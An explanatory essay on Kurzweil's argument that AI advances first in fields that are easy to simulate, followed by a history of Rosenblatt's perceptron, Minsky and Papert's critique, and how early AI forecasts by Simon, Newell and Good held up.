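# Kurzweil's prediction of simulation-driven progress, and how AI forecasts since the 1960s have held up

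## What Kurzweil said about data and simulators

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early reading machines for the blind and joined Google in 2012 to lead a team working on language. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) introduced him as a futurist. His most famous forecast is that machines will match human intelligence by 2029.

In talks during 2017 and 2018, Kurzweil made a less famous claim about where artificial intelligence would succeed first. He argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI, need about a billion examples to do well, and that in many fields nobody has that many. A computer can generate the examples if it can simulate the field, so he expected AI to succeed first in board games and mathematics, then in driving, and last in biology. Neural networks had attracted big claims before, in a first wave of enthusiasm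 around 1960 that later collapsed. Kurzweil saw a little of that wave in person in 1962, when, at fourteen, he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the perceptron.

### Networks, examples and simulators

It is hard to write rules for spotting a dog in the road through a car's camera, because a wet dog seen from behind has very little in common, pixel by pixel, with a dry one in profile. A neural network needs no such rules. It is a program of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a result. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the picture, and the last outputs a number for how likely the picture is to contain a dog. MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning* describes how the early layers come to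 respond to simple features, the next ones to more complex features such as corners, and so on up to whole objects. "Deep" learning is the training of networks with many layers.

A training program sets the network's weights automatically. Engineers give it a photograph, called a training example, along with the right answer ("dog" or "no dog"), called a label. The program compares the network's output with the label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next photograph. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, speaks of many thousands or even millions of labelled pictures for a dog recogniser. After training, the network can judge photographs that were not in the training set.

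The car has to brake for the dog as well as recognise it, and learning to brake by trial and error on real streets could kill dogs. The network can instead practise in a simulator, a program that imitates some part of the world, in this case a street with traffic and an animal running out. The network brakes or fails to brake, the simulator calculates what would have happened, and the training program adjusts the weights. Developers can then move the software into a real car. A simulator can also label every picture it generates automatically, because the program itself placed the dog in the scene.

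### The argument

Kurzweil called "Life begins at a billion examples" a motto of the field and did not claim to have coined it. Worth's *The Evolution Revolution* records him using it on a panel the day after the US presidential election of November 2016, and he repeated it in almost the same words for the next two years. He offered no measurement or derivation for the number. Ford's figure for dogs is about a thousandth as large.

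He did offer an example, the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first trained its program AlphaGo on about a million moves from master games played online. In *Touching the future*, a talk to the Singularity group, Kurzweil (2017) said this produced a fair player that an average amateur could beat. That is some evidence that a million examples were too few for Go, but not that a billion is the right number, so it seems best to read the motto as "far more than people can usually supply".

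For pictures of dogs and cats Google did have a billion labelled examples, and Kurzweil gave this as one of his reasons for working there. Most subjects have nothing comparable. In the 2017 talk he called finding a way around the shortage the big research challenge. That November, in a conversation transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he added that the best way to get examples is to learn from people. (The remark came up sideways. A Senate staffer had asked whether machines would absorb the hostility of the internet, and Kurzweil was explaining where AI gets its biases. The edited version by Thompson (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, keeps the passage nearly word for word.)

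DeepMind got around the shortage by having AlphaGo play against itself. The rules determine who won each finished game, so the system can label moves by whether the winning side made them and keep producing labelled examples for as long as the computers run. In the 2017 talk, Kurzweil called this "one approach". At the Council, he warned that it is "not always feasible" for messier real-world problems, but he had not yet explained what makes it feasible.

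Kurzweil explained when a system can create its own data in *Future of Intelligence*, an MIT lecture that a course schedule reposted by Tencent Cloud dates to 24 January 2018. He recalled discussing this with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and gave the condition: "You have to have some way of simulating the world." He made the same argument later in 2018 in his interview with Ford, who let his interviewees revise their words before publication. The simulation condition and the ranking of fields based on it therefore date from 2018. The 2017 talks contain only the motto, the shortage and the example of Go.

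### The ranking of fields

Go and chess come first because their rules fit on a page, even though the games are hard to play well. Mathematics belongs with them because its axioms take up a page or two. Kurzweil told Ford that the axioms of number theory are no more complicated than the rules of Go.

Short rules make it possible to build an exact simulator that takes little compute to run, and a checker, which is a program that reliably decides whether an answer is right, though the subject may still be hard. A program can apply the rules of Go without error and decide who won, and it can apply the axioms of arithmetic and decide whether a proof is valid. Kurzweil did not distinguish between making examples and checking them. In games and mathematics the same rules allow both, but in other fields a program may make examples that it cannot check. For example, software could generate endless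 plausible molecules when nobody has a cheap way to find out which ones would cure anything. Kurzweil also did not explain where a mathematics program would get its problems. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but mathematics has no opponent, so the problems have to come from somewhere else.

A driving simulator has to be built from real driving because no set of rules describes what cyclists do, whereas a Go program can start from the rules alone. At MIT, Kurzweil said that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had driven three and a half million miles on roads, used the recordings to build what he considered a quite realistic simulator, and then driven a billion miles inside it. That is almost 300 simulated miles for every real one.

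Kurzweil said that biological simulators exist but "aren't perfect", and that what a system learns from them will only be as good as they are. Still, he told Ford that biology and medicine were the next exciting area to attempt, and he thought a working simulation would allow clinical trials in hours instead of years.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that a simulator need not be perfect, only accurate enough for skills learned in it to transfer to the physical world. That was manageable for a robot hand turning a Rubik's Cube, but it becomes far harder as tasks grow more complex. This seems right, and it complicates the ranking, which should then compare tasks rather than fields. A narrow problem in biology might have an adequate simulator while driving through a crowded junction in the rain does not.

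When Kurzweil spoke, AlphaGo had already surpassed the best human players, so for games he was explaining a known result. Waymo was already practising in simulation, but how far the driving software would get was still a prediction, as were his claims about mathematics and biology. He ranked the fields by how hard they are to simulate. The order in time is an inference from that ranking, though a natural one because he called biology "next".

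### Two caveats

Kurzweil thought software that could learn from very little data, as people do, was a more interesting way forward than simulation. He liked to say that if your boss tells you something once or twice, you might actually learn it. He told Ford that people do this through transfer learning, applying what they know from one situation to a rather different one. His own research followed a theory that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of some 300 million small modules arranged in a hierarchy, each of which learns a simple pattern. He expected software built on that plan to need far fewer examples. If he or anyone else succeeded, the shortage of data would matter much less, and the ranking would be much less useful.

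The other caveat concerns language, which is not in the ranking even though Kurzweil called understanding it the holy grail of AI. Google had billions of sentences, but none were annotated with their meaning. Any annotation would itself have to be in language, which the machine could not understand. Kurzweil called this a chicken-and-egg problem and expected progress from average to superhuman performance to take longer in language than it had in Go.

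The problem arises only if a network needs labels, and there was already some reason to doubt that it does. Google had trained a network on unlabelled images from YouTube, and MIT Technology Review reported that one of its units came to respond to cats, although nobody had told the system what a cat was. The network had more than a billion connections, at a time when most had between one and ten million. In the primer to his book, Ford described learning from unlabelled data as one of the field's most promising avenues and one of its hardest problems. Kurzweil's answer to the missing labels was his hierarchy of modules.

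### Four propositions that could be false

Stripped of the anecdotes, the argument comes to this:

1. A neural network needs something like a billion training examples to do well, and a million will leave it mediocre. Expert performance by a network that had seen only a few thousand examples of anything would count against this.
2. Examples that a program generates can replace examples from people, and can carry a system past the best human performers. A system that practised at length in an exact simulator and never outgrew its human teachers would count against it.
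3. What a system learns in a simulator is only as good as the simulator. Strong results in the real world after training in a crude simulator would count against it.
4. Fields give way to AI in the order in which they are easy to simulate: games and mathematics, then driving, then biology. Biology overtaking driving would refute the order. A breakthrough in biology that owed nothing to simulators would undercut the reason for it, whenever it came.

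None of the four has a date. Kurzweil bases his dated forecasts instead on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price-performance of information technology improves exponentially, so one can extend the curve to estimate a year. He uses it to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a billionfold increase in human intelligence, which he calls the Singularity, by 2045. At MIT he added that medicine was about a decade away from adding more than a year to most diligent people's remaining life expectancy each year.

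Kurzweil's predictions about dates and about simulators can be wrong independently of each other. Human-level AI could arrive when he predicted with little help from simulators, or simulators could matter just as he said but everything could take forty years longer.

### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast can be graded if people who agree on little else could agree on whether it came true. It needs a date and a test, and preferably a probability.

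At least one of Kurzweil's forecasts comes close, with a date and a test but no probability. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Alan Turing's 1950 paper does not explain how to administer it, so Kurzweil and Kapor spent six months arguing over rules. They settled on questioning that lasts for hours, because simple tricks could fool a judge for a few minutes.

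Ford asked his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of existing. Kurzweil answered 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered 2200. The probability is useful because someone who gives even odds expects to be wrong half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster and a long run of such forecasts is much stronger evidence. But Ford did not specify a test for "human-level AI", so two honest people could look at the same machine in 2029 and disagree about whether Kurzweil was right.

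A forecast can hardly fail if there is no way to test it. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes Kurzweil as saying that by the end of the 1990s most software would be intelligent, "but it won’t necessarily be called AI". This prediction has a clear date but no measure of "intelligent", and its second half answers in advance the objection that nobody calls the software AI. The Singularity is also hard to test because, as *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out, he defines it loosely, as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and plenty of people would say that of the last century. Kurzweil has partly conceded the point about AI. In April 2026 he told a San Francisco conference that although the definition of artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) may be vague, the technology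 will certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to 이 (2026) in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, published in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

Vague tests also produce very different accuracy scores. In 2010, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Thompson, introducing him at the Council on Foreign Relations, credited his early books with 96 or 98 percent accuracy.

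The simulation argument is hard to judge by this standard. It gives no dates or probabilities, but its ranking of fields could still prove wrong. Kurzweil never said what would count as success in each field. In games it might be beating the world champion, and in mathematics proving a theorem that had defeated the specialists. In driving it could be carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and in medicine a treatment that regulators approve on the basis of simulated patients. These criteria are not equally demanding, and a critic who chose an easier one for biology, such as predicting the shape of a molecule, might get a different order.

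## The perceptron and its critics, 1957–1971

The perceptron, the machine that Kurzweil went to see in 1962, began as a theory of the brain. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, first described it in 1957. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), Rosenblatt explained that he had been looking for a way a brain could spread a memory over many cells instead of keeping it in one place. Engineers cared more that the perceptron learned from examples, by a rule simple enough to work through on paper.

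### The learning rule

A perceptron unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which is 1 (on) or 0 (off). If the sum reaches a threshold θ, the unit fires and its output y is 1. Otherwise y is 0.

Call the right answer to a training example t. If y matches it, nothing changes. If not, every weight changes by the rule

w ← w + η(t − y)x

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. When the unit stays silent but should have fired, t − y is 1, and the weights on all the active inputs go up. When it fires but should have stayed silent, t − y is −1 and they go down. An input that was off keeps its old weight, since it had no part in the mistake. The threshold moves the opposite way to the weights, by η each time.

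Take the function "or", which is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. Start with both weights and the threshold at zero, set η to 1, and go through the four possible inputs in order, again and again. The first is (0, 0). The total is 0, which reaches the threshold of 0, so the unit fires when it should have stayed silent. Both inputs were off, so only the threshold changes, from 0 to 1. Next comes (0, 1). The total is 0 again, which is now below the threshold, so the unit wrongly stays silent. The second weight rises to 1 and the threshold drops back to 0. The unit makes five mistakes in all:

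| Pass | Inputs | Total | Threshold | Output | Right answer | w₁, w₂, θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

From then on it answers all four correctly, with both weights and the threshold at 1.

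Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answers and every example keeps recurring, the perceptron's learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Olazaran (1991) dates the rule to 1960 in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, later said that he had not believed Rosenblatt's claim at first.

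The usual proof treats the weights and the threshold together as one arrow, w, which starts at zero. It reverses the sign of every example that should leave the unit silent, so that an answer is right when w and the example are less than 90° apart. It assumes that some arrow w* of length 1 gets every example right with at least γ to spare, and that no example is longer than R. With η at 1, each correction adds an example to w, which moves w at least γ further in the direction of w*. After n corrections, w is therefore at least nγ long. But a correction happens only when w and the example are at least 90° apart, so by Pythagoras the square of w's length grows by at most R² each time, and w is at most R√n long. Both limits can hold only if n ≤ (R/γ)². For "or", that allows at most 27 corrections, and the run in the table took five.

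With two inputs, the points where the perceptron's weighted total equals its threshold form a straight line, and the unit fires on one side of it. The learning rule can therefore find suitable weights only if a straight line separates the inputs that should make the unit fire from those that should not. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If no such boundary exists, the rule keeps changing the weights forever.

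Rosenblatt put two more rows of units in front of units like this one. A "retina" of light sensors fed a row of association units, each wired at random to some of the sensors, and these fed the response units that gave the answer. Training changed only the weights into the response units, which is why people call the machine a single-layer network although it has three rows.

### What the Navy showed and what Rosenblatt promised

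The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. According to the New York Times report that Olazaran quotes, the computer saw 100 squares placed at random on the left or right of a field and named the side correctly 97 times. Rosenblatt said that it had learned the difference after thirty or forty squares. (Retellings often have punched cards marked on the left or the right, and fifty trials.)

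The task was easy because the perceptron could solve it with positive weights on the right half of the field and negative weights on the left, without having to recognize squares. Olazaran points out that if the Navy had scattered triangles and squares over the field in the same way, the perceptron could not have distinguished them.

The newspaper reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The promises it attributed to Rosenblatt himself were more modest. He reportedly said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. Instant translation of speech needed one more step, which he called difficult. None of these predictions had a date, so nobody could grade them as forecasts. Neural networks now do everything on Rosenblatt's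 own list, so he mainly misjudged how soon this would happen.

In 1961 Rosenblatt complained that the press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. His own excited prose weakens the complaint. In his laboratory's summer bulletin, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". A few pages later he conceded that the perceptron developed so far, if left to itself, ended up giving the same answer to every input. Marshall Yovits, who ran the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the agency had welcomed the publicity because it needed public support to keep supporting research.

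Rosenblatt also calculated in the bulletin that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 percent of the time on shapes it had already seen and 85 percent on new ones. With endless training, both figures would settle at about 89 percent, and more association units would push them towards 100. He reported that simulations had confirmed the main predictions. Two hundred examples is far fewer than Kurzweil's billion, but telling squares from circles is also much simpler than interpreting a street scene.

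The hardware, called the Mark I, was built by 1960. It had 400 photocells, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), with 512 association units and eight response units. Each adjustable weight was a dial turned by an electric motor. The machine filled a room, and Olazaran notes that one with thousands of such weights would have been impractically large. It learned to recognise letters of the alphabet. In *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, a tribute by a former student, Nagy (2011) observes that this was no feat in itself, because commercial machines had been reading print for several years. The Mark I was new because it learned its letters by being corrected when it went wrong. Smithsonian Magazine describes a perceptron being trained in the same way to sort slides of faces into men and women. It classified George Harrison of the Beatles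 as a woman because of his hair, and the researcher pressed the switch marked "wrong".

### Kurzweil's two visits in 1962

Kurzweil had written to the leaders of two rival schools of AI. Minsky led the symbolic school, which wanted to write down the rules of intelligent behaviour and program them. He had built a neural network machine in 1951 but then turned against the approach. Rosenblatt led the connectionists. The two men had known each other since they were students at the Bronx High School of Science, and audiences enjoyed their quarrels at conferences.

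In the 2017 talk, Kurzweil recalled that Minsky gave him a whole day, as if he had nothing else to do. When Minsky heard that the boy was going to see Rosenblatt next, he said, "oh don't waste your time with that".

Kurzweil visited Rosenblatt anyway and brought printed letters in several typefaces. The perceptron could read them only in Courier 10. Rosenblatt told him not to worry, because he could feed the output of one perceptron into another, and that output into a third, and the system would generalise better with each added layer. Kurzweil asked whether he had tried it. Rosenblatt said he had not, but it was high on the research agenda. According to Kurzweil, Rosenblatt had still not tried it when he died nine years later, in a sailing accident on his forty-third birthday.

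The trouble with typefaces is consistent with a limitation Rosenblatt had already described in print. A perceptron treats two images as similar if they light up many of the same photocells, but a letter lights up different photocells when it is set in another typeface or moved slightly to one side. In Rosenblatt's example, a perceptron that has learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina has to learn again in the lower half. He also acknowledged that to play checkers (draughts), a perceptron of this kind would need to be taught the right move for every conceivable position, whereas an animal or a person can learn the rules and skip most of the training.

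Adding layers was a reasonable way to help perceptrons generalise. Several association units can each detect the same feature, such as a corner, in different parts of the retina. If they all feed one unit in a second association layer, that unit responds to a corner anywhere on the retina. Rosenblatt had analysed networks like this and claimed that they generalised much better.

### Had Rosenblatt really never tried it?

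Rosenblatt had tried at least part of it before Kurzweil's visit. *Principles of Neurodynamics*, published as a report in March 1961 and as a book the next year, has chapters on perceptrons with an extra layer of association units. Another chapter covers training the connections between the retina and the association units, which the standard perceptron left fixed. It calls the method the "back-propagating error correction procedure".

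The difficulty in training an inner layer is that nobody knows the right answers for it. A teacher can say that the response should have been "triangle", but not which association units should have fired. Rosenblatt passed the blame backwards by rolling dice. After a wrong response, the procedure looks at each association unit in turn:

- If the unit fired and its signal pushed the response the wrong way, the procedure marks it, with some probability p₁, as one that should have been off.
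- If it was silent but its signal would have helped, the procedure marks it, with probability p₂, as one that should have been on.
- If it was silent and would not have helped, the procedure still marks it as "should have been on" with a small probability p₃, so that no unit drops out for good.

It then adjusts the incoming weights of the marked units, much as the ordinary rule does. Rosenblatt proved that with bounded weights this reaches a solution in finite time, with probability 1, whenever a solution exists. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on the network repeatedly reaching, by chance, arrangements that allow a solution, and eventually staying in one long enough to find it. That could take a very long time.

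His colleague Carl Kesler ran the procedure on two computers, training networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one set of runs, twenty perceptrons with fifty association units each learned under various settings of the three probabilities, including zero, which left the inner wiring fixed. If the inner weights changed too readily and the threshold was low, the network became unstable and learned more slowly than with fixed wiring, because the inner wiring shifted while the outer layer was still learning from it. In another set, the networks had only twenty association units for forty patterns. Training the inner layer helped when each unit had fifty possible connections, but made little difference when each had four.

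Kurzweil's statement is wrong as it stands, but it is close to right if it means that Rosenblatt never stacked many trained layers and got them to read letters in any typeface. Rosenblatt had run one extra trained layer on a toy problem, with mixed results. In the same book he listed an efficient way to train the inner connections among the problems still to be solved, so "high on our research agenda" was a fair answer to the fourteen-year-old Kurzweil. His later machine, Tobermory, took in sound through 45 filters and passed it through two layers of association units, with 1,600 units in the first and 1,000 in the second. By Nagy's account, its 12,000 weights were all between the last association layer and the response units.

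Researchers lacked a way to work out how much each inner weight had contributed to an error. A unit that is either on or off gives almost no clue, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect and occasionally flips the unit's output. Nagy finds no indication that Rosenblatt ever considered gradient descent, which measures the error as a smooth quantity and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Researchers eventually trained deep networks with methods like this.

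### What one layer cannot do

Change a single answer in the "or" example and the learning rule never finishes. "Exclusive-or" is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, so it differs from "or" only at (1, 1), where the answer is now 0. For one unit to compute it, the weights and threshold would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. Inputs (0, 0) must leave the unit silent, so 0 < θ.
2. Inputs (1, 0) must make it fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
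3. Inputs (0, 1) must make it fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
4. Inputs (1, 1) must leave it silent, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. By the first, θ is positive, so 2θ > θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so training cannot find any.

Adding one unit solves the problem. The new unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, each with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 1. At (1, 1) its total is now 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it correctly does not fire.

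Researchers knew early that single-layer perceptrons were limited. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show this in a 1961 review, eight years before *Perceptrons* made the example famous. He also knew that adding layers would remove the limit, but that nobody had a general way to train a multilayer network.

A full perceptron can sometimes do more than the single unit in the proof, because one of its association units may happen to be wired to detect "both on". Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible image can learn any classification. But a retina of 400 photocells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits, so the useful question is what a perceptron can do with association units that are practical to build.

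Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician, answered it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked how many points of the retina each association unit must take input from to solve a given problem, and called the smallest sufficient number the problem's order. Some problems have a low order however large the picture is, while for others the order rises as the picture grows. The worst case is parity, the problem of telling whether the number of lit points is odd, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs. To solve it, at least one association unit must take input from the entire retina.

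Kurzweil remembers the problem of connectedness from the book's cover, which showed two maze-like figures, only one of which was a single connected piece. The proof that connectedness has no fixed order roughly works as follows. On a sheet of squared paper, every other row is inked, with m blank rows between the inked ones, and a few marks are added in the blank rows. The whole figure is connected only if every blank row contains at least one mark to bridge the gap. So any machine that detects connectedness can also detect whether each of m separate rows has a mark in it. Minsky and Papert had already proved that this second task needs association units that take input from m or more points, if each row is 4m² squares long. The sheet has about 8m³ squares, so the required number of points grows at least as fast as the cube root of the size of the picture.

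The bound is mild for small pictures. For a sheet of 252 squares, the minimum is three points per unit, and the Mark I's association units could take up to forty. For a million squares, the minimum is about fifty. Because the minimum keeps growing with the size of the picture, a perceptron whose units each see a fixed number of points will fail on connectedness once the picture is large enough. This is true however many units it has and however long it is trained, even with a billion examples or a perfect simulator.

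The book also describes a small step-by-step program that easily determines whether a figure is connected, by moving around the picture and remembering no more than two positions at a time. People seem to do something similar. Kurzweil says a person needs a minute or two to solve the puzzle on the cover, which is about as long as it takes to trace the lines with a finger.

The book proves very little about networks of several layers. Minsky and Papert noted that if the units in every layer see only a limited number of points, the order of what the network can compute is limited too. But that limit loosens quickly with depth. If each unit takes ten inputs, a unit in the second layer can depend on a hundred points of the picture, and one in the sixth on a million. With no restriction on the units, a layered network can compute anything, which Minsky and Papert thought made it too general to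 say much about. On adding layers, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and in the same sentence called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Kurzweil was mathematically correct when he pointed out in a 1999 book that the theorem applied only to single-layer networks.

### Did the book end the funding?

In the 2017 talk, Kurzweil said that *Perceptrons* killed all funding for neural networks for 25 years. The gap was nearer twenty years, since neural networks were back in the late 1980s. A bigger problem for his claim is that two of the leading American groups had given up on neural networks before the book appeared.

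Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had published its own learning rule for a single layer in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. It then spent years trying to train two. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 the same rule was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and the group went where the success was. Engineers later built the rule into modems and long-distance telephone lines, where it cancelled echoes. (The group also renamed its "adaptive linear neuron" an "adaptive linear element", neurons having gone out of fashion.)

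Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had a neural network machine called Minos, but they could not train a second layer either. By 1965 or 1966 their money was running out, and Rosen recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the programming language of the symbolic school, and began work on a robot.

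Minsky gave much the same account when Olazaran interviewed him. He said there was a great wave of projects in the early 1960s, but the machines were very limited, and by 1965 people were getting worried. Liu similarly writes, in the one-line summary of his *Yuxi on the Wired* essay "The Perceptron Controversy", that connectionism died in the 1960s "from technical limits to scaling".

The critics still contributed to it, because their attacks began before 1969. Minsky had been criticizing perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and in print by 1961, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Funding was part of the motive. Minsky said that he and Papert began working out the theory when neural network groups were seeking money for bigger machines that seemed unpromising. Papert admitted in 1988 that "some hostility" had been behind the research,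 and that they had felt funding and effort were being wasted.

Olazaran calls the book the final push in a controversy that was already nearly over. In a later article, he argues that the official history, in which a proof showed that the approach had to be abandoned, was a product of the symbolic school's rise. As a sociologist, he doubts that evidence alone ever settles a scientific dispute. But his own interviews are fairly good evidence for a simpler explanation. Widrow left the field because he could not train the second layer, not because someone had out-argued him. He said so twenty years later, when neural networks were popular again and he had good reason to blame Minsky. The book probably did most of its damage afterwards, by giving newcomers and funders a respectable reason not to look again. That is harder to document, because people seldom record the research they decided against.

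Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons after other researchers had stopped. Late in his career, he also experimented on rats, looking for the chemical basis of learning.

Minsky and Papert responded differently to their reputation for having ended perceptron research. Papert (1988) treated it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which the standard history had given him a part. That year he and Minsky reissued *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue that restated its lesson for a generation they thought had missed it. In 1994 Minsky compared the book to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, as a work "often cited but never read". Kurzweil says that Minsky, shortly before he died, told him he regretted the book's effect on funding, having seen how well neural networks were doing. That may well be true, but Kurzweil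 is the only witness, and in the same talk he wrongly says that Rosenblatt never tried a second layer.

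## Forecasts of thinking machines and the funding cuts, 1957–1980

The symbolic school, which outlasted the perceptron, made larger promises than Rosenblatt had, and several of its members gave dates for them. Two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*, citing the verse in Genesis where the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's.

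### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon told his audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", though he warned that examples were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the ones he gave. One program had learned to tell an O from an A, another designed small electric motors, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew the rudiments of chess. On this evidence, and the speed of research, he predicted that within ten years:

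1. a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a computer will write music in which critics find "considerable aesthetic value";
4. "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about what such programs are like.

The deadline was therefore November 1967, and machines missed it in chess and mathematics by about thirty years.

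IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, 29 and a half years after the forecast's deadline. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted to a mailing list that autumn, Sullivan (1997) pointed out that the match was not for the official world title. A literal reading is awkward anyway, because the forecast made an exception for rules that bar computers, so a chess federation could excuse it in any year by keeping them out. A more sensible test is whether a machine could beat the best human player in a serious match, and Deep Blue passed it.

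Simon's theorem prediction came true in 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts. In 1976, almost nine years late, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They planned the proof themselves and used a computer to check a long list of cases. In 1996, 29 years late, a program at Argonne National Laboratory found its own proof that Robbins algebras are Boolean, a problem in logic that had been open for more than sixty years. Sullivan objects that the program did not "discover" the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. But Simon used the same word in his speech for finding proofs of known theorems, so 1996 seems the fairest date. Anyone who thinks the Robbins problem too obscure to be "important" could instead choose 2026, when AI settled famous problems, 59 years after the deadline.

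The music forecast is nearly impossible to grade, because Simon did not say which critics he meant, or how many. By a lenient standard, it was already close to true when he made it, since he mentioned in the same speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing in the style of Palestrina and that "a competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting.

The psychology forecast was plainly false in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter of the idea of the mind as a program. The centre had a computer, but debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours it ran each week in 1965–66. As late as 1969, the centre had not simulated any thinking. Psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a program once personal computers reached their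 laboratories in the late 1970s. If loose talk of the mind as a program counts as a "statement", the forecast came true perhaps fifteen years late.

The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. Simon and Newell answered in their *Letter to the Editor* that they used the words in exactly the sense they have when applied to people. A writer in Fortune (1958) said only that a computer might "someday" prove a new theorem. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a man who had seen the articles about Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

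Simon never retracted his predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is generous, since the most precise part of the forecasts was their ten-year limit, although machines eventually reached at least two of the achievements he had chosen.

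### Longer deadlines

Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to discount new ones. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

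The context is a weaker defense of Simon's forecast than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines beat them by least, even if machines can do every job. He expected people to stay employed, but he still said that machines would be technically able to do all the work, and they were not able to in 1980 or 1985.

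In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nobody had built one by the end of 2000. Since he claimed only that the odds were better than even, that miss alone should not count heavily against him.

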